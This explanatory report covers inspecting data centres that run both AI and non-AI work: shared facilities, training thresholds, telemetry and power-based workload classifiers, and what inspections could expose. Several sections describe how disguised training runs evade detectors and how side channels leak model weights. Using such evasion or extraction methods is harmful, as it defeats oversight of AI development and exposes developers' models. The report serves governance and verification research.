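# Inspecting Data Centres That Run Both AI and Non-AI Work

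## What is a dual-use data centre, and why inspect one?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses many computers and the power supply, cooling and network connections they need. A dual-use data centre does both artificial intelligence (AI) work and other work, often for private companies and government agencies at the same time. For example, some of its computers may train a chatbot while others simulate a storm or a nuclear warhead.

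These data centres matter for regulating AI because the largest AI systems depend on them. Governments might agree not to train models beyond a certain size, or a parliament might forbid companies from releasing a powerful model before testing it. Somebody then has to check what the computers are doing. This is awkward even in a building that runs only AI. In a shared building, the inspector also comes close to work that the rule doesn't cover, some of which is a trade or state secret.

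### The parts that matter

An accelerator is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A server, also called a node, holds a few accelerators. Servers sit in cabinets called racks, and a fast internal network connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, has 44,544 accelerators in 11,520 nodes, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gives 87 racks and a power draw of 30 megawatts, which works out to 512 accelerators per rack and about 670 watts per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the machine. Photographs in ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* show copper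 and optical network cables running beside liquid-cooling pipes at the back of the racks, with rows of disk storage behind the main machine. Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer* reported that an upgrade raised the supply to Livermore's main computing floor to 85 megawatts, with about 15 more for cooling. Electricity comes to the building as a whole, so a meter on that supply would record the combined power use of every computer inside.

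The operator runs the facility. A tenant is a customer whose work runs there, and may rent anything from part of one server to a whole hall. A workload is a computing job. AI workloads are either training, which produces or changes a model, or inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions.

Scientific simulation and AI used to need distinctly different hardware, but the two kinds have been merging, according to The Star's *US Energy Department unveils supercomputer that merges with AI* (2025). The accelerator chips in Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, can do both kinds of work. A simulation usually needs very exact numbers, stored in 64 binary digits, because small errors grow as the calculation proceeds. AI training tolerates much coarser numbers of eight binary digits. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which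 operates Lux, rates each chip at 78 trillion operations a second on the exact numbers and 5,000 trillion on the coarse ones, about 64 times as many. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told reporters at the dedication of El Capitan, another supercomputer, that it and AI training systems have "basically the same building blocks", configured differently.

An inspector who finds an accelerator therefore learns what someone could run there, but very little about what is actually running. An outsider might be able to infer the kind of job from signs such as power draw, a technique called workload classification, but that is a separate and harder problem.

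### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Export-control officials use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a chemical that can go into either a pesticide or a nerve agent. For data centres, the term also covers machines that do both AI and non-AI work. A facility can be dual-use in one sense but not the other, though people often confuse the two.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs both AI and other work and has almost no civilian users. It simulates nuclear weapons. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*, the laboratory's announcement as reproduced by Livermore Chamber, also lists AI assistants trained on classified data among the machine's planned uses. All of this is government work, and most of it is secret.

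Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, openly mixed AI with other work. During its first year, its users studied materials, DNA and the electricity grid. One team ran tens of thousands of quantum-mechanical calculations a day and used the results to train machine-learning models of how atoms behave, finishing a new model within 24 hours, according to the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). A rule limiting inspections to AI work would have been hard to apply there, because the same people ran the simulations and the training on the same chips within a day, as steps in one project.

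Conversely, a cluster that only answered prompts with one language model, for a hospital group and a defence ministry, would do purely AI work but serve both civilian and military customers.

A data centre can mix AI with non-AI jobs, civilian with military customers, or both, and each mixture makes inspection difficult in a different way. Violations are harder to detect when AI and non-AI jobs share machines, because a forbidden training run might pass as a simulation. Having military customers on the same machines as civilian ones makes inspections more contentious, because governments object to outsiders near state work even when the outsiders came to inspect something else.

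### Four degrees of sharing

How much an inspector sees by accident depends on how closely users share the data centre. They share it most closely when they use the same chips at different times, and the Lux supercomputer is designed to work this way. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that the machine was live. It has more than 4,000 accelerators in over 500 nodes. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (one node-hour is one server working for one hour) go to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. The other half is for paying public- and private-sector users, including AMD, which invested in the machine and will use its time for development and testing. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) describes this as sharing computing power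 and infrastructure.

A Lux customer can use its hours for single-node jobs or for jobs that take up nearly the whole machine, and the operator adjusts how the machine is divided between types of work as demand changes. An inspector's record of which racks run simulations could therefore be unreliable within days. The security rules already allow export-controlled data, and the Oak Ridge facility plans a stricter level that would also allow health records and data covered by US arms export regulations. So Lux may become dual-use in both senses.

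Venado changed in the same way, but more slowly. After a year of open science, Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025, and by August it was running o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Its uses now include research on how plutonium ages. Similarly, El Capitan ran a prize-winning tsunami warning system before its classified operations began (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Both machines switched to classified work without being moved. A declaration, meaning an operator's own statement of what machines it has and what they do, can therefore go out of date even if the hardware doesn't change.

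Sharing a hall is a looser arrangement. El Capitan, a nuclear weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, stands next to Tuolumne, a machine of similar design and about a tenth of the size that does unclassified science. No chip does both kinds of work, so an inspector could in principle count and examine Tuolumne's accelerators without touching El Capitan's, though both machines would be in the room. That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The laboratory let reporters look at El Capitan, and ServeTheHome's photographer walked the aisles with some of the rack doors off. It was evidently willing to show the cabinets and cables while keeping the work secret, but a press tour doesn't show how it would treat a foreign inspector with instruments. The laboratory also lets external collaborators buy time on certain systems.

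On a shared campus, the buildings are separate. The clearest cases are commercial data centres on US military land, which are still mostly plans. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026) announced in March that the investment firm Carlyle would negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build and run the sites. The Army projected first operation at Fort Bliss for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and at Dugway for fiscal year 2029. In November, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reported that the Army was inviting proposals for nine bases, with 25-year leases and a deadline of 18 January 2027.

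It is not yet clear how much military work these sites will do. *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power"), a report by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the Army's long-term idea as campuses that combine commercial computing, the processing of sensitive military data and on-site energy. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reported that the developers may sell excess computing power commercially, though the parties had not announced key terms when the article was published.

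The Air Force has a different plan for its own bases. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, private firms will own the data centres there and mainly serve commercial customers, and the Air Force does not promise to use them at all. A data centre on a military base may therefore do no military work. Where feasible, the Air Force will move the base fence so that staff can reach the site without passing military security. The position of the fence could determine how hard the site is to inspect, because if the fence is not moved, inspectors would presumably have to pass a military checkpoint even for a purely commercial inspection.

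The loosest tie is a common operator. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing to the public and also runs separate groups of data centres, which it calls regions, for the US government. Amazon dates its first government region to 2011 and its first for top-secret work to 2014. The top-secret region is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks. In November 2025 the company announced that it would invest up to $50 billion more to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and simulation across its secret, top-secret and other government regions. AWS's commercial customers include OpenAI, which rents GPUs under a $38 billion deal, according to Constellation Research's *AWS to invest $50 billion for US govt HPC, AI infrastructure*.

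An inspector who visited one of Amazon's commercial buildings would see nothing of the classified ones. But if a rule required Amazon to declare every accelerator it owns, the total would include those in the top-secret regions, and anyone who knew the commercial figure could subtract it to work out how many are classified.

### What the inspector would have to confirm

AI needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Proposals for checking AI rules concentrate on chips because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, only the hardware is physical and can readily be controlled. In their terms, the prover is the party that must show it is keeping a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. A verifier can use satellite images and intelligence work to learn the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but it needs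 the prover's cooperation to learn reliably what the chips compute.

The most basic thing an inspector can confirm is how many accelerators a facility has and where they are. This doesn't require reading anyone's data, but it doesn't show what the accelerators are used for. The count is useful mainly because other checks need a total to work from.

A more demanding task is to confirm that no undeclared training above some threshold takes place. Such thresholds are usually set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations and training runs at 40 per cent of an accelerator's maximum speed. The smallest allocation that Lux sells is enough to run 3,200 accelerators for a total of eighteen days, spread over six months. If each chip can do 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, the total is 3,200 × 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>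 × 0.4 × 1.56 million seconds, or almost exactly 10<sup>25</sup>. A customer with the minimum contract could therefore just about reach the limit by training in stages on a machine that other customers use for physics.

An AI inspection has to cover non-AI work if it is meant to rule out undeclared jobs. A tenant can show that one declared job was harmless, but showing that no undeclared job ran requires accounting for every accelerator that could have run it, including those used for non-AI work such as weather forecasting. This is usually called compute accounting, which means checking that the declared jobs add up to all the computing the facility could have done.

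The third possible aim is to confirm that only approved models run, such as those that have passed safety tests. Counting operations does not help much with this, because the inspector has to know which model is running, and that brings the check closer to a developer's most valuable property. Running a model can take far fewer chips than training it, so a ban on any use of an unapproved model would have to cover even single servers, while a ban on mass deployment would not.

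*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must establish that declared uses of computing are what the prover claims and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. Inspecting a shared facility is relevant to all of this except the search for hidden sites. The paper covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of AI chips for several months, so as to leave smaller activities alone. Harack and colleagues, more pessimistically, assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case small data centres need checking too. This disagreement greatly affects how many dual-use facilities would need inspecting, because many universities, hospitals and laboratories have a few hundred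 accelerators but very few have thousands.

Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect provers could evade the technical methods until research on those methods has made substantial progress.

### Who is inspecting

An inspection works differently depending on who carries it out. A domestic regulator can demand records and punish refusal under national law, and the prover it faces is usually a company. It belongs to the same state as any government tenant in the building. Its staff can apply for security clearances, though a clearance does not oblige a defence ministry to let them in.

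A hired auditor has only the powers that a contract gives. The operator or the AI developer typically chooses and pays the auditor, and agrees in advance what the auditor may see and publish. This makes access easier to arrange, since the client can write confidentiality into the terms and leave out the classified hall. It also weakens the result, because the client can hire someone else next year and the auditor cannot demand to see anything the contract excludes.

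Inspection by a rival state is the hardest case. The rival has no authority in the host country beyond what a treaty grants, and the prover is now the host government, which could order a company to falsify its records or pressure employees to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for methods that work even against a state determined to hide a violation, and they consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. The host also has reason to be suspicious, because the rival's inspectors could be collecting intelligence. Under many agreements the states would inspect each other, so each would be both prover and verifier.

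Most of the detailed thinking concerns this last case. Baker and colleagues say that domestic regulation would benefit from verification too, but a method that satisfies two hostile powers will often be more elaborate than a regulator needs. Conversely, an auditor's signed report that reassures a company's customers would carry little weight with a foreign government.

### An invented facility

An imaginary data centre makes these problems easier to compare. It has one operator and 20,000 accelerators, a little under half as many as El Capitan. If it used as much power per chip as El Capitan, it would draw about 13 megawatts, and probably more with newer AI chips. Four kinds of user share it.

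| Users | Accelerators | Kind of work | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer | 10,000 | Training and inference | One private company |
| Rental customers | 4,000 | Mixed jobs that change from day to day | Many, mostly private |
| Scientific simulation | 3,000 | Non-AI, according to the declaration | Universities and public agencies |
| Classified government work | 3,000 | Unknown to outsiders | The state |

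Inspectors could easily count the chips in three of the four blocks, but in the classified block even the number might be sensitive. Their search for unapproved models would start with the AI developer, but the rental block is probably a better place to hide one, since tenants come and go and a single rented server could be enough.

How much the classified block matters for undeclared training depends heavily on the threshold. If the chips match those in Lux and training keeps them 40 per cent busy, the 3,000 classified accelerators could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 19 days, and the AI developer's 10,000 could do so in about six. At that threshold, any of the four blocks could break the rule within three weeks, so skipping the classified one would leave a large gap in the inspection. The classified block would need more than six months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> and over five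 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. At the highest threshold, an inspector could skip it with much less worry, unless the government had similar blocks in other buildings and could train one model across all of them.

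## Can an outsider tell AI work from other work without reading it?

An outsider can often tell what kind of job a computer is running without reading the code or the data. In published tests, this workload classification works very well on ordinary jobs and noticeably worse on some disguised ones. In a shared data centre, the number of innocent jobs is probably a bigger problem than disguise. Even an accurate method could raise many more false alarms than true ones at a site that runs thousands of innocent jobs.

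### What can be measured from outside

The most detailed readings come from the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters that measure processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds and the data moving to and from the rest of the server. Cloud companies can also record the traffic between servers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports, based on six interviews with cloud providers, that they often already collect such readings to run their services better.

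Software under the operator's control reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report invented values or replay old ones. An inspector can avoid this by clamping a sensor around the cable that powers the chip. The sensor records only the current, but it can do so millions of times a second, and the operator cannot edit the result. However, somebody has to install the sensor inside the server and make sure nobody interferes with it. A meter on the building's main supply is much less intrusive, but it records only the total power drawn by everything inside.

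*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another option for GPUs whose counters can't be trusted. The method uses delays in calculation and memory access to estimate how heavily a GPU is in use.

None of these readings contains a customer's files or a model's internal numbers, although they can leak some secrets indirectly.

### Why training leaves a pattern

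Training a neural network means repeating a three-step cycle many times. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each of the network's internal numbers should change to reduce its errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The computer then makes those changes in the optimizer update. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it.

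Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that training stands out most because of the update. They clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and saw the current dip for a moment during the update. They attribute the dip to memory speed, which limits the update and leaves the processor with less to do.

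Large training runs have another rhythm, because many chips have to work in step. They all calculate, then exchange results, then calculate again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the typical cycle at about one second, with power falling by about 30 per cent during the exchange. A chatbot service usually lacks this rhythm because users' requests start and finish at different times. But many scientific simulations also advance in repeated steps, so a regular rhythm does not prove that a job is AI training.

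### The 95 per cent figure

Some policy papers cite an accuracy of 95 per cent for workload classification. The figure comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released monitoring records for 3,430 labelled jobs and invited other researchers to classify them. Their best attempt reached 93 per cent. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) reported more than 95 per cent.

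This result is weaker evidence for AI inspections than it sounds. All the labelled jobs were neural networks and the task was to tell 26 kinds of network apart, so the challenge did not test whether a classifier could separate a neural network from a weather model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) nevertheless cites the result as 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training.

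Heim and colleagues were more cautious, noting that researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and probably with more standard software and data than real customers use. They also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

### A test with non-AI jobs and disguises

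Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) describes a much more relevant experiment, which tested whether a classifier could tell if a GPU was training a model. The researchers read nine counters once a second, covering processor use, two measures of memory use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. Reading them did not measurably slow the jobs.

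They made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 did not involve AI: 65 were scientific calculations, 36 were cryptocurrency mining, 36 were graphics or video processing, 34 left the GPU idle and 14 were miscellaneous.

The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. It labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly on runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training (its false-positive rate). The false positives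 included both inference and non-AI work.

The statistics about change over time turned out to be necessary. In a separate check on one GPU model, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that involved no training. A rule based only on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would have mistaken 101 of them for training, because their ratios fell within the range for training.

They then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. It caught all the disguises it had been trained on. To test it against new ones, they left each family out of the training data in turn, and detection averaged about 92 per cent. Detection fell to 43–87 per cent in the hardest cases, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. A regulator using this method would therefore want to keep its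 classifier secret and update it often. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguises that spread training over several GPUs. This is encouraging, because any training run big enough to matter for most proposed rules would need many GPUs.

The largest runs used only eight GPUs, all in one server, whereas the training runs that treaties would target might use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips communicate so much, but they have not tested this. They also used chips from only one maker. Lux and El Capitan use AMD accelerators, so a classifier for them would need new data. The non-AI runs came from fewer than twenty workloads. A national laboratory or a big cloud company runs a far wider range, and the classifier might misclassify some of it as training.

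The results also depend on counter readings that nobody has tampered with. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need hardware to protect the readings, sign them, and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. This protection matters less if the suspect is a tenant, because the operator controls the machine and can check the counters itself. If the suspect is the operator or its government, the method is of little use without it.

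The current sensor avoids the problem of false counters, and its results are similar. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. A version trained to detect disguised training caught at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by three methods it had not been trained on. For a fourth method it caught 48–88 per cent, depending on the model, and an extra test for the dip in current during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But every recording came from the same GPU.

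There is already some evidence that such classifiers work poorly on data from outside the study that produced them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings, which came from the same kind of GPU and sensor as theirs. One mistook every recording of a permitted job, a language model reading prompts, for training. The other made this mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector would not have known in advance which of these errors to expect.

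### False alarms on a busy site

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 permitted jobs that involve no training, and 10 undeclared training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag about 306 of the permitted jobs (3.06 per cent) and almost all of the undeclared runs (98.9 per cent). Only about 3 per cent of the inspector's 316 or so alarms would be real. If the undeclared runs used the disguise that is hardest to detect, about 4 of 310 alarms would be real.

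Each alarm creates a demand for closer access to somebody's work, which could mean reading the job, even though the method's attraction is that nobody has to. In this example, about 306 of those demands would concern legitimate work, some of which might belong to a drug company or a defence ministry.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, thirty times lower than it is, for half of the alarms to be real. The classifier estimates the probability that each window is training, so an inspector could reduce false alarms by acting only on high probabilities, but would then miss more training.

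The calculation is rough, because Rahman and Tajdari's rates are for 30-second windows and I have applied them to whole jobs.

A job that runs for an hour has 120 such windows. If errors fell at random, about 98 per cent of innocent one-hour jobs would trigger at least one false alarm, so an inspector would have to wait for many flagged windows before acting. Waiting would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors were random, but they probably cluster in a few unusual programs that resemble training from start to finish, and waiting longer would not clear those programs.

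Ignoring small jobs would help more, at least for rules about large training runs. A tenant running 100 accelerators like those in Lux at 40 per cent of maximum speed would need about 19 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If only 200 of the 10,000 permitted jobs were large enough to matter, the expected number of false alarms would fall to about six. The inspector would still have to check whether several small jobs were parts of one large run. Ignoring small jobs would not help enforce a rule against running unapproved models, since a single server may be enough to run one. The remaining jobs would also include the largest scientific simulations, whose owners may be the least willing to explain them.

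### Comparing a job with its declaration

An inspector could instead check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it ran permitted work, and fitted a detector to those recordings without any examples of training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

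At that false-alarm rate, 20,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The estimate is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. An inspector could presumably combine the readings from chips that work on the same job, though Kimpson did not test this.

This approach suits a building that runs a few predictable kinds of work, but it is much harder to use in a shared one, because an alarm means only that the work is undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the detector was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Tenants would therefore have to declare every kind of job they run, including simulations that the rule does not cover, and let the inspector record examples. The recordings would have to span several days, because a short recording from a single day led to false alarms on 29 per cent of the same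 work on other days. The inspector would also have to make sure no training took place during the recording, or the detector might later fail to flag training. A university that runs the same climate model all year could perhaps manage this, but rental customers whose jobs change daily probably could not.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the system for checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An anomaly starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation. This seems the right way to treat alarms from any of these methods, though the inspector would still have to ask for more access.

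### Power readings for a whole building

Power use is good evidence that a large computing site exists. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that even 16 H100 GPUs with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Parshall's method is for finding undeclared sites, so inspectors would still have to establish what declared sites are running.

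Total power draw is nearly useless for telling AI work from other work. El Capitan could use its 30 megawatts to simulate a warhead or to train a language model. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study had measured how often it would raise false alarms.

Total power is also a poor guide to how much computing took place. A chip's power equals its energy per operation times its operations per second, plus an overhead for things like idle circuits and cooling. A meter measures only the total, and the energy per operation varies with the data and with how the chip runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100, even with the number format fixed. The same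 amount of electricity could therefore run about twice as many operations in one case as in the other.

They calculated that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use a faster format. In an actual test, they hid work equal to 41 per cent. Further checks and assumptions, including re-running the declared work, reduced the theoretical limit to about 6 per cent, but nobody can yet do all of those checks.

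The rhythm of a data centre's power use is more informative than the total. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second, and a program that tracked the rhythm of training as it sped up and slowed down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The strongest disguise they found escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed for training.

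These results are promising for a building that is supposed to do only inference. But all the power data came from a simulation, and the false-alarm rate is for a site dominated by inference, so it doesn't estimate how often a climate model would set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a regular schedule, and that a non-AI program with a similar cycle could trigger it.

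In the imaginary facility with 20,000 accelerators, the AI developer has half of them and may train models openly. A meter on the shared power supply would often pick up a training rhythm from this permitted work, but could not show whether another training run was under way in the simulation block. Separate meters for each block would help, if the building's wiring allowed them, but they still would not show whether a regular cycle in the simulation block came from physics or AI.

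### What a classifier cannot settle

Even with a perfect classifier, an inspector would still have to find out who the customer is and what the job is for. Identifying the customer takes billing records and identity checks. The classifier would not reveal the job's purpose either, because training the same model on the same chips would produce much the same power pattern whether the customer was a hospital or a criminal group.

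It also could not show whether a model is dangerous, which depends on what the model can do. An alarm does not even establish that a useful model exists. Kimpson included a run that calculated all the usual changes to a network and then discarded them, and the detector flagged every window of it. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that cloud providers would need direct access to a customer's code or data to verify details such as which data the customer had used or whether it had run a particular safety test.

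The hardest jobs to classify in a shared facility may be those that mix AI with other work, such as the Venado project that combined quantum-mechanical calculations with model training. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably distinguish AI from graphics and scientific computing, but this assumes that each job belongs to one category. Even if a classifier labelled each stage of a mixed project correctly, the inspector would still have to decide whether the project as a whole counted as AI.

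Some jobs cannot even be divided into AI and non-AI stages. In a climate simulation where a neural network replaces the slow calculation of how clouds form, each step includes some inference. If the network also learns as the simulation runs, each step includes some training too. Rahman and Tajdari treat scientific computing and machine learning as separate categories, so their accuracy figures give little indication of how a classifier would label such a job.

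Whoever writes the rule has to decide how to treat scientific jobs that include some neural-network training. A rule that covered all such training would bring in a great deal of ordinary science. Exempting jobs with a scientific purpose would make the rule depend on purpose, which no power meter can measure. A limit on the number of training operations seems more workable, but the inspector would need to know what share of the job was training. A large climate simulation could run more operations in total than the limit allows, even though nearly all of them were physics, and the university running it would probably have to open up the job to prove that.

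## What do operators and their customers stand to lose from an inspection?

An inspection can expose an AI developer's models and methods, an operator's costs and weak points, and confidential business information from tenants the AI rule doesn't cover. The damage depends mostly on what the inspector does. Counting chips reveals fairly little, but copying network traffic could expose a whole model.

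### What each act of inspection could expose

A rival could use a count of accelerators to work out how much computing a company has bought and estimate how large a model it can train. If the AI developer's 10,000 chips in the imaginary facility matched those in Lux and ran at 40 per cent of maximum speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. The rival could also make a rough estimate of the project's budget by multiplying the chip-hours by the going rental price. The count can hurt the operator too, because a customer who learned that a third of the chips had no tenant could bargain for a lower price.

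Job logs give away more, because they typically list who ran each job, when, on how many chips and whether it finished. This exposes customers' identities and how busy the machines are. An AI developer's log would also show how many small experiments came before a large training run, and which ones failed. An experienced rival could learn a good deal about a training method from this without seeing any code. Customers outside AI have similar worries, since a drug company's log might show a large molecular simulation months before the company announced a new project. Replacing names with numbers would help, but a big customer with a regular schedule could still be recognisable.

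Tracing the network cables shows how the operator has connected the chips and how many of them can work closely together on one model. Operators compete on network design, because chips spend less time waiting on a better network. A complete map would also show a saboteur which switches to attack. Photographs like those of El Capitan's cables reveal much less, because they do not show where each cable ends. An inspector would need that information to establish that two groups of chips cannot work together.

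Copying network traffic exposes the most. Traffic between a chatbot service and the outside world contains users' questions and the model's answers. Inside the data centre, chips that train a model together exchange the changes they have calculated and, in some set-ups, parts of the model itself. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Most of these are weights, the internal numbers that training produces. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte disk. A recording of unencrypted traffic could therefore contain the developer's most valuable asset, the model's weights, on a disk that is easy to carry away.

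### What power and radio signals reveal

Even power measurements, which seem harmless by comparison, can reveal something about a model. Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector picks up the rhythm of training from a building's power supply, note that this rhythm varies with model size, the number of examples processed at a time, how the work is split among chips, and the hardware. Developers may consider several of these secret, but a rival would probably struggle to work out any one of them from the rhythm alone, because they all affect it. The rhythm also slows when chips overheat or network links become congested, so a long recording might show how reliably a competitor's machines run.

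For a chatbot company, utilisation may be the more sensitive fact. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models, for planning purposes, how the power used to serve language models depends on customer traffic and the service's configuration. A competitor would want to do the reverse and estimate traffic from power. The paper does not test this, but a rough estimate of how demand rises and falls seems feasible where one service fills a building.

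Readings from individual chips are more revealing. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second while it ran various models. Their classifier used two-minute recordings to identify the model's family, with 95 per cent accuracy for language models and 91 per cent for vision models. It always identified the number of layers and attention heads correctly, which are two basic features of a model's design. However, it was choosing among a small set of designs it had already seen, and the largest public language model tested had about three billion weights. Recognising an unfamiliar model spread over thousands of chips would presumably be much harder.

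The researchers considered an attacker who rents a slice of the same GPU as another customer and can read its counters without special permission. An inspector would therefore not always be the first outsider with access to such information. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should turn the counters off for security-sensitive uses. That would protect customers from one another, but Rahman and Tajdari's training detector relies on those counters.

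More detailed counters can expose users as well as models. *MoEcho* (2025) describes attacks on models that send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The attacks compromise users' privacy by combining a leak from the GPU's memory system with readings from its performance counters, which show how much text each expert handles.

Physical signals can also reveal weights, though so far only on a very small scale. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. They held a probe against the exposed chip, chose the network's inputs, and generally needed at least a hundred thousand recordings. They also pointed an antenna at a consumer GPU running a language model with about a billion weights, and found that its emissions leaked information a metre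 away, through glass. These results are very far from the theft of a model with a trillion weights. The danger is greater for a company that has adjusted a small part of a public model, because a thief would need only the adjusted part.

These results give an operator good reason to object to some instruments and much less reason to object to others. The probe took 20 billion readings a second from within a few millimetres of the chip. Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs two readings a second from the building's power supply. An agreement that fixed the meter's location and recording rate would remove most of the risk to model weights, but the readings could still reveal utilisation.

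### Tenants who have no part in the rule

An AI developer subject to AI rules can expect inspections. A weather service or a bank in the same building gains nothing from inspections, and may have chosen the operator because it keeps customers' work private. The operator owes these customers confidentiality and may be unable to look at their work even if it wants to.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner of an AI model wants to hide it from the operator and the users, while the users want to hide their data from the operator and the model's owner. The operator wants to assure both that it can see neither the model nor the data. One way to satisfy everyone is a secure enclave, a protected part of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware also turns off monitoring counters inside the enclave. The operator can therefore give inspectors billing records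 for a tenant using an enclave, but not the contents of the job or detailed readings from inside the enclave. A current sensor on the power cable would presumably still work.

When tenants share a data centre, more parties can also refuse an inspection. If an inspector needed consent from 50 tenants to account for all the chips in a building, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of all 50 agreeing would be about 8 per cent. A single refusal would matter if the tenant rented a thousand accelerators, though it might not if the tenant rented only one server.

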